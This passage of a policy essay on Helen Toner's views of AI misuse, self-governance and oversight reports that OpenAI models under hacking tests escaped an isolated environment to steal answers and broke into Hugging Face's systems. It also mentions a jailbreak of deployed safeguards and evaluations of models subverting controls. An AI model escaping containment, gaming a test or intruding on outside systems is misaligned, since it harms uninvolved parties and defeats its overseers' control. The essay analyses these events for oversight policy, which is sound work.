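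She then says that these "are not actually the right recommendations", because she isn't an expert in either field. That leaves the most difficult part of the plan to other people. She is more certain about the kind of effort she wants. Much of it doesn't involve AI, and local governments, startups and individuals can start on it without waiting for an international treaty.

Limited nonproliferation can make the buffer longer by delaying its end, for instance by keeping the newest models private for months or years before anyone releases an open equivalent. Better forecasts can also lengthen it by starting it sooner. Toner praises AI companies for running uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task such as making a bioweapon. OpenAI had written that its Deep Research tool was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner concluded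 that the buffer for this capability had already begun in April 2025, and that work on defences should begin too.

Toner supports some delay, so she disagrees with many supporters of nonproliferation less than her title suggests. When she presses them, she often finds that they want to hold back open releases for a year or two and are at least as worried about AI taking over as about terrorists. She suspects that some of them talk about terrorists because it sounds more respectable, and she thinks this makes them less credible. She doesn't put Hendrycks and colleagues in this group, and she seems to be right, since their proposed ban on publishing virologist-level models has no end date.

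Toner acknowledges that her plan could fail. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, she doesn't "particularly like our chances". Even a single threat could leave too little time. If someone discovered a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking, there would be almost no buffer in which to adapt. She doesn't extend the argument to takeover by AI itself. People have a lot of experience adapting to dangerous tools in the wrong hands, but none dealing with machines more capable than humans.

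A buffer also helps only if a workable defence can be built. A software company can send out a patch in a day, which nobody can do with a vaccine. Someone who thinks engineered pandemics are close to Bostrom's black ball could accept Toner's argument about hacking and still want a permanent ban on models that can design pathogens. The ban would become harder to enforce every year as such models got cheaper to build, but the difficulty of enforcing it doesn't make a defence any easier to build. Toner gives no way of telling in advance which threats society can adapt to.

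Toner's October 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, gives a reason to start building defences early. She argued that AI may keep improving while remaining oddly bad at some things. Models that scored around 50 percent on a test of PhD-level science questions struggled to determine whether two lines crossed once or twice. She thinks this unevenness could persist because some tasks are hard to grade automatically, some depend on knowledge that nobody has written down, some involve an opponent trying to trick the AI, and some require physical work.

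In a passage she added to the published transcript, she applied this to defence. If progress is uneven, the use of AI in cyberdefence and biodefence could lag, so people should push it forward now. Waiting for better AI to strengthen these defences might make sense if progress were smooth. Two of her four reasons seem particularly relevant here, because cyberdefence always involves an opponent and much of biodefence happens in laboratories and clinics, where AI still needs people to do the physical work.

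### The controls she still supports

Toner's argument against fixed-capability targets doesn't rule out controls on frontier AI, and she supports several. In the nonproliferation post, she wrote that chip export controls are "useless" for stopping someone from stacking eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build a cluster of several hundred thousand. She thinks the firmware that Hendrycks and colleagues want to use against terrorists is more promising for verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

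She went into more detail on the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2025. She judges an export control by what the other country will do if it can't buy from you. Refusing to sell it light bulbs is pointless, because it will buy them elsewhere. But only one company, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so she thinks the case for controlling certain chipmaking equipment is "really solid". She finds the case for controlling the chips themselves more complicated. The US government first justified those controls by citing China's military and its human rights abuses, although drones and facial recognition don't need giant data centres. She thinks preventing China from building very advanced AI makes more sense as a goal, but she says nobody has good evidence on how much the controls help Chinese chipmakers by giving them a protected market.

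The Gulf raises the same question about who should have very large amounts of computing power. In June 2025, Toner wrote *Building supercomputers for autocrats probably isn't good for democracy, actually*, a post about Stargate UAE, a data centre project in the United Arab Emirates that involves OpenAI. She told 80,000 Hours that she could see the attraction, since the Gulf has land and energy and America has chips, and that there might be few drawbacks if the United States fully controlled the site, like a military base. But she worried about giving a hereditary autocracy that bans political parties its own world-class supercomputer. She also rejected the argument that China would otherwise supply the chips, because reports of the deal mentioned hundreds of thousands of next-generation chips and China couldn't meet its own demand. In July 2026, the Trump administration lifted restrictions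 on exporting advanced AI chips, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

She told the podcast that American companies should try to match the best open-weight models but wait perhaps six, 12 or 18 months before releasing the weights of their own most advanced models. This would give them time to find out what a model can do while they can still withdraw it or add safeguards.

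In the same interview, she put China six to 12 months behind the American frontier; in 2023 she had accepted an estimate of two to three years. If a Chinese company publishes a comparable model after nine months, an American company that waits 18 months hasn't kept the capability scarce for that whole time. The delay still gives the American company time for testing, which was Toner's stated reason, but the length of the buffer depends on when the first capable developer publishes.

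Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, could make that gap smaller. AI companies do it with their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic has reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used more than 24,000 accounts and 16 million interactions to do it to Claude. In April, Toner (2026) told senators in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that the evidence for such campaigns was strong, but that nobody could tell from public information how much they helped. She warned against assuming that Chinese progress rests on theft, because Chinese researchers are "genuinely innovative". Distillation also can't copy a whole model, as stealing its weights would.

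She therefore asked Congress for measures that would help against several threats at once. The Justice Department could clarify that antitrust law lets AI companies work together against distillation and other misuse. The government could also share more intelligence with these companies and press them to improve their cybersecurity. She made no recommendation on chip exports, although she called access to the best chips a major advantage for American companies.

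Toner also warned that attempts to block distillation would catch legitimate customers. An example came two months later, in June, when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model and switched requests that looked like distillation to a weaker model without telling the user. Researchers objected, and the company apologised and made the switch visible, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*.

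### The buffer for AI hacking in 2026

The clearest test of Toner's idea so far began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too good at hacking for a general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave it to selected organisations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software, which is very close to what Toner had proposed a year earlier. *Monday AI Radar 21*, a newsletter on LessWrong, described this as a head start for defenders and included an estimate that releasing Mythos as an open-weight model at that point would have caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

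The danger may have been smaller than that. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) said the Mythos models would be a massive leap if Anthropic's claims were true, but noted that sceptics accused the company of exaggerating. Some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. If those tests are a good guide, Anthropic alone couldn't decide when this level of ability spread.

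The restrictions also did not last long. On 9 June, Anthropic began selling Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public with safeguards. Three days later, Amazon told the White House about a jailbreak, a way around those safeguards. According to the Stimson Center, the White House responded by barring all foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic withdrew both because the rule was too complicated to follow. By November, it was selling a newer version of Fable. A company or government can cut off access to a hosted model in this way, but not to an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

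An open-weight model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would end the buffer, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish open models. If Toner's 2025 estimate of a six-to-12-month gap still holds and applies to hacking, a Chinese company would match Mythos Preview between October 2026 and April 2027.

By Toner's definition, the buffer began when people could first see the capability coming, which was before the announcement in April. She was recommending preparations in April 2025, which would make the buffer between a year and a half and two years long. Even that is probably short compared with the time a water company or hospital needs to overhaul its security.

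Project Glasswing gave some defenders a chance to use the time, but it covers only part of what Toner recommended. Her first and most mundane suggestion was to get ordinary operators of critical infrastructure to change their practices. Giving a powerful model to a select group of defenders does little for organisations that haven't installed last year's software updates.

Restricting access can also hurt defenders. When security staff at Hugging Face, which distributes many of the world's open-weight models, were responding to an intrusion in 2026, hosted models refused to help, so they turned to a Chinese open-weight model. Identity checks like those Hendrycks and colleagues propose might have solved this if a provider had verified the staff beforehand. An organisation that hasn't arranged this before an attack will need a model it can run itself, and under Toner's rule for open releases,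 that model should be six to 18 months behind the best.

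## Why Toner rejects company self-governance and what oversight she proposes

Much of what Toner recommends against misuse depends on AI companies holding back when it costs them money, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. She doesn't trust them to keep doing so unless someone outside the companies can make them, a view she set out in a May 2024 article for *The Economist* with Tasha McCauley, who had also voted to fire Altman.

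The two were "cautiously optimistic" about OpenAI's self-governance when they joined its board, but their experience there persuaded them that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" (quoted in Business Insider, *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted*, 2024). They thought events since Altman's return supported this view, because he had regained his board seat and senior safety staff had left.

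They also rejected the popular argument that governments should leave AI alone, as they did the internet in the 1990s. According to The Digital Speaker's *The Illusion of Self-Governance in AI and the Need for Regulation*, which paraphrases the article, they blamed that approach for some of the internet's worst problems, such as child exploitation, and credited regulation for seat belts and safe milk. They suggested transparency requirements and incident tracking so that governments could see what was happening.

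Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined OpenAI's board after the crisis, replied in *The Economist* within days. They rejected Toner and McCauley's account, cited the WilmerHale review, and said that in six months of almost daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming". Business Insider also quoted their assurance that the board was taking "commensurate steps to ensure safety and security". These points don't address the argument about profit. A chief executive can be frank with a board that knows it can't remove him, and Toner and McCauley's point was that outsiders shouldn't have to rely on a board's assurances.

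### What one failed board can prove

Toner explained most of the causal argument when she testified to a Senate subcommittee that September. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, Toner (2024) said that frontier AI takes billions of dollars and very scarce researchers, and that a company attracts both by looking like a winner, so it has to move fast. Nobody has a settled way to measure the risks, so there is no clear bar for a model to pass before release. At some companies, the launch date therefore determines how much safety work gets done. She asked the senators to imagine planning rocket launches that way. She said her time on the board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line".

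Her own experience supports this argument less clearly than she suggests. By her account, the board fired Altman because it couldn't trust what he told it, so the profit motive didn't start the conflict, though it probably helped decide the outcome. In the *Harvard Law Review*, *Developments in the Law* attributes Altman's reinstatement both to Microsoft, an investor and supplier, and to employees OpenAI couldn't replace. Many employees also had a financial stake in the company.

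City Journal, a conservative magazine, calls the directors naive for assuming that they could easily replace Altman. A board that had explained itself and won over the staff first might have succeeded, so the failure may have been due to poor execution. But the same article quotes Altman's biographer, Keach Hagey, who wrote that investors weren't going to fund "a company that could self-destruct as easily" as OpenAI had shown it could. If she is right, a more competent board would have had the same problem later, because investors will avoid a company whose directors are really able to stop it, and a company without investors can't stay at the frontier.

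The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita, whose work Lawfare discusses, thinks internal safeguards will fail unless some power in the company's basic structure can counterbalance the chief executive. OpenAI's board formally had that power and used it to remove Sam Altman, but he was reinstated within days.

Anthropic, which is structured differently from OpenAI, provides better evidence for a general claim against self-governance. Thomas (2026) reports in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models. The company explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Competition was enough to cause this without anyone overthrowing Anthropic's board, so a more honest chief executive or a tougher board probably wouldn't have changed the outcome at OpenAI for long.

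Toner and McCauley claimed only that self-governance isn't reliable. Two failures at two leading companies make that plausible, though they don't show how often self-governance fails. Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, disagreed, telling Olson (2025), in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*, that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate." He thought companies such as OpenAI were "working really well" with the researchers in London who tested their models. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview also supports his view. But self-governance can work in some cases and still be unreliable, so these examples are compatible with Toner and McCauley's claim.

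### What she asked Congress for

In the 2024 testimony, Toner asked for what she called "light-touch, adaptive" measures:

- Developers of high-stakes AI would have to disclose information about training data, safety and capability tests, risk management, internal deployments and real-world incidents.
- Congress would support outside auditing, for example by requiring audits of some systems and creating a federal authority to license auditors.
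- Employees would have legal protection when they raised safety concerns that existing whistleblower law doesn't cover.
- Congress would clarify who is liable when AI causes harm.
- The government would hire more technical experts and fund research on measuring and understanding AI.

The only licence on this list is for auditors. Toner commended Senators Blumenthal and Hawley for their work on a framework that included licences for developers, but they were the two senior members of the subcommittee she was addressing, and her praise doesn't necessarily mean she supported that part of it. She expected oversight to get stronger as AI did. One approach she liked was the "if-then commitment", in which a company says in advance which safeguards it will adopt if its models reach a given level of ability. Companies had made these commitments voluntarily, and she thought they could help shape official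 oversight.

Toner faced a harder audience at the House hearing in May 2025, because it was about protecting trade secrets. According to the official record, the House Judiciary Committee's *Protecting Our Edge* (2025), the chair, Darrell Issa, warned against forced disclosure "under the guise of transparency". John Villasenor, a professor at UCLA, added that a government database of how companies protect their models would become a target list for foreign spies.

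Toner replied that the information companies most need to protect hardly overlaps with what the public most needs to see. Companies need to protect their models, the algorithms behind them and the training datasets. Outsiders need test results, the goals that developers train models to pursue, risk management practices, data on internal use, and whistleblower reports. Companies could share information that is both sensitive and important with the government through secure channels, or with independent auditors who sign a nondisclosure agreement and work in the company's offices.

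On-site audits deal with most of Villasenor's objection. Risk management includes security, and he wants to keep security information out of government files, but an auditor on site can check it without taking it away. Toner had also become more careful about training data. In 2024 she wanted disclosure about it, but in 2025 she listed datasets among the secrets to protect. She may have meant only summaries in 2024.

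By April 2026, Toner was also asking for data on how far companies had automated their own AI research. Many researchers think AI that speeds up AI research could produce a runaway feedback loop, and she didn't want that to happen in secret. She urged senators to pass Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act and noted that the government could already use the Defense Production Act to require companies to share information.

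At the same hearing, Senator Dick Durbin asked whether the government should be more involved in developing AI. Toner called the mismatch between the technology's strategic importance and "how little involvement government has in developing it" unprecedented, according to IPWatchdog's *Broader Concerns Over AI Emerge in Senate Judiciary Hearing*. But she had criticised the idea of a single government AI project the year before, and in her written recommendations she asks the government to learn more about frontier AI, not to build it.

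### The Hugging Face incident and internal deployment

In July 2026, Toner got a concrete example of what she had been warning about. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its most advanced public model and a more capable unreleased one. To steal the answers and get a high score, the models escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, whose staff detected and stopped them.

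In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call the incident the first publicly verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved company's systems entirely on their own. By their timeline, the models first tried to escape around 9 July, and OpenAI found no evidence of it until 18 or 19 July. On 21 July, OpenAI announced what had happened. Toner told Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, that she wanted OpenAI to share "far more details" so that people could "learn from it rather than blowing past it".

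A week after the announcement, Toner (2026) argued in a Fortune article, *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, that American policy was misdirected. The White House had recently begun, in effect, to require safety tests before companies released their most advanced models widely. Those tests may protect customers, but they do nothing about internal deployment, a company's use of its own models, including unreleased ones. These models can now operate a computer much as a person does, and they have a strong tendency to find unintended ways of reaching the goals people give them, so they can harm outsiders long before release. Toner thinks governments should oversee AI companies as they already oversee chemical plants and laboratories that handle deadly pathogens, covering what happens inside them as well as the products they sell.

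Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) supports her inference. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued that checks on the final version of a model could not have caught the incident because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it wants to do the earlier checks, but the incident's timing is hard to dispute.

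The details support Toner's argument less well than she suggests, though. One of the two models was already public, so a release test had presumably not revealed the danger. The models also escaped during a test, with some of their safeguards deliberately reduced, rather than during OpenAI's ordinary work. The incident shows that a model can do harm from inside a company, but it is weaker evidence about the risks of everyday internal use.

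Toner's first remedy is to run the existing release tests on a company's best internal model at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter. This is practical enough. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all given METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access to their most capable internal models early in 2026. But the escape happened during the sort of test that Toner wants companies to run more often. OpenAI failed to contain the models or notice that they had escaped, and a quarterly test of what a model can do wouldn't necessarily reveal either weakness.

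The ideas she saves for "the longer run" fit the incident better. Laboratories must use stronger protections for more dangerous biological materials, and a similar rule for AI would address containment directly. Resident examiners, the teams of regulators who work inside major banks, could check whether anyone was watching the models. Incident reporting would address her main complaint, that the public knew of the hack only because the two companies chose to disclose it. It's odd that she leaves this for later, since she and McCauley had suggested incident tracking two years before.

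### Evaluators by invitation

AI companies adopted a version of the resident examiner before Congress did. In September 2026, the leaders of several companies called for slower AI development and promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic gave six METR staff this access in October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company compared them to resident bank examiners and said it could require narrow redactions in their reports but couldn't veto the reports.

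OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert the controls placed on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

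Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that the programme fell short of the pledge, but was pleased that OpenAI had done it at all "when no one was forcing" it to.

That is also the main difference from banking. A bank examiner works for the government, and the bank can't narrow the inspection or decline to renew it. OpenAI's assessors have agreements with the company they assess. One advantage they have over bank examiners, whose findings are usually confidential, is that they can publish. Apollo Research also negotiated the right to disclose the limits on its work publicly. But publication may not change what a company does. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026)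 warns that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions.

State laws are binding but narrower. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also starts in 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

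Together these laws contain much of what Toner requested in 2024, but they might not have helped with the Hugging Face incident in July. Covino and colleagues think the incident probably fell below the reporting thresholds in all three, and that the laws would require little more than a summary even if an incident were reportable. No federal rule required a report either. Covino and colleagues recommend a standard procedure for reporting incidents that involve internal models, which is close to what Toner wants, and suggest that the White House extend its voluntary testing framework to internal deployment.

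### Letting the companies regulate one another

Thomas, a law student at Harvard, agrees with Toner that companies can't restrain themselves individually, but would have them regulate each other. His model is FINRA, the industry-funded body that regulates American stockbrokers. It writes binding rules and can fine members or ban them for life. Every brokerage firm has to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, can reject or change the rules.

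For AI, Congress would create a supervising agency and require every frontier company to join a similar body. Thomas suggests building the body from the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group. Each company would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors. The body could update technical rules immediately, subject to later review by the agency, and could suspend a model released without the required tests.

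This answers Toner's causal argument quite well, because a company that spends time on safety no longer falls behind rivals that don't. It also uses experts the government struggles to hire. But the companies might write rules to suit themselves. Thomas accepts that perhaps a dozen members, all with great political influence, would need close supervision, but he replies that they already shape policy through lobbying and that their rule-making would at least be public.

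He is less worried than Toner and McCauley about rules keeping out new competitors, because frontier models already cost billions and compliance would add relatively little. That may be true of the companies now at the frontier, but it won't reassure a smaller company that hopes to get there more cheaply. His examples also mostly concern tests before release, so his regulator would need separate rules for internal deployment to avoid the blind spot Toner identified.

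### Amodei's plan and Postrel's rules

The most ambitious recent proposal comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that AI capabilities were advancing too fast for safety work to keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) set out principles for legislation. Frontier companies would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could block risky training. A company would also wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei does not want a general pause.

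Toner doesn't appear to have published a view of this plan. Comparing it with Postrel's five rules for a dynamist order is an outside interpretation that she might not share.

The testing and the evaluators fit Postrel's rules best. If the evaluators could publish, more people would have knowledge they could act on and use to criticise companies. If several organisations did the work, they could also develop competing methods within one legal framework, which is roughly the fifth rule.

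The wait is harder to judge. It would bind rivals to a promise that no company can realistically keep alone, so it does well on enforceable commitments. It also applies to internal deployment, where Toner says policy is weakest. But somebody has to decide what counts as a "much stronger" model, and a rule that depends on that judgement is far from the simple, generic rules Postrel has in mind. The wait would also slow competition among the companies it covers, though it might give those behind them a chance to catch up.

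The power to block training is the least dynamist part, because it lets one authority overrule everyone else's judgment. It resembles the licensing that Toner rejected, except that a developer can presumably go ahead unless the government objects. It might be a narrow safeguard if officials could intervene only on published grounds, with a quick appeal, but if every developer had to seek clearance first to avoid being blocked, it would in effect be a licence.

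David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Anthropic does have something to gain. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had pointed out in September that it was winning the AI race and preparing to go public, and he questioned whether the industry should police itself at all. Anthropic already has evaluators in its offices, so a law requiring them would burden it less than a rival without any. But the wait would probably set back the company with the strongest models most, and by Karpf's account that was Anthropic.

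In 2024, Toner and McCauley told policymakers to "act independently of leading AI companies" when writing rules, and to watch for regulatory "moats" that protect early movers. By that standard, whether Amodei's plan is regulatory capture depends less on his having written it than on who decides which companies the law covers, what counts as a much stronger model and when the government may block a training run. If Anthropic supplies those definitions and Congress copies them, Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture will have some merit.
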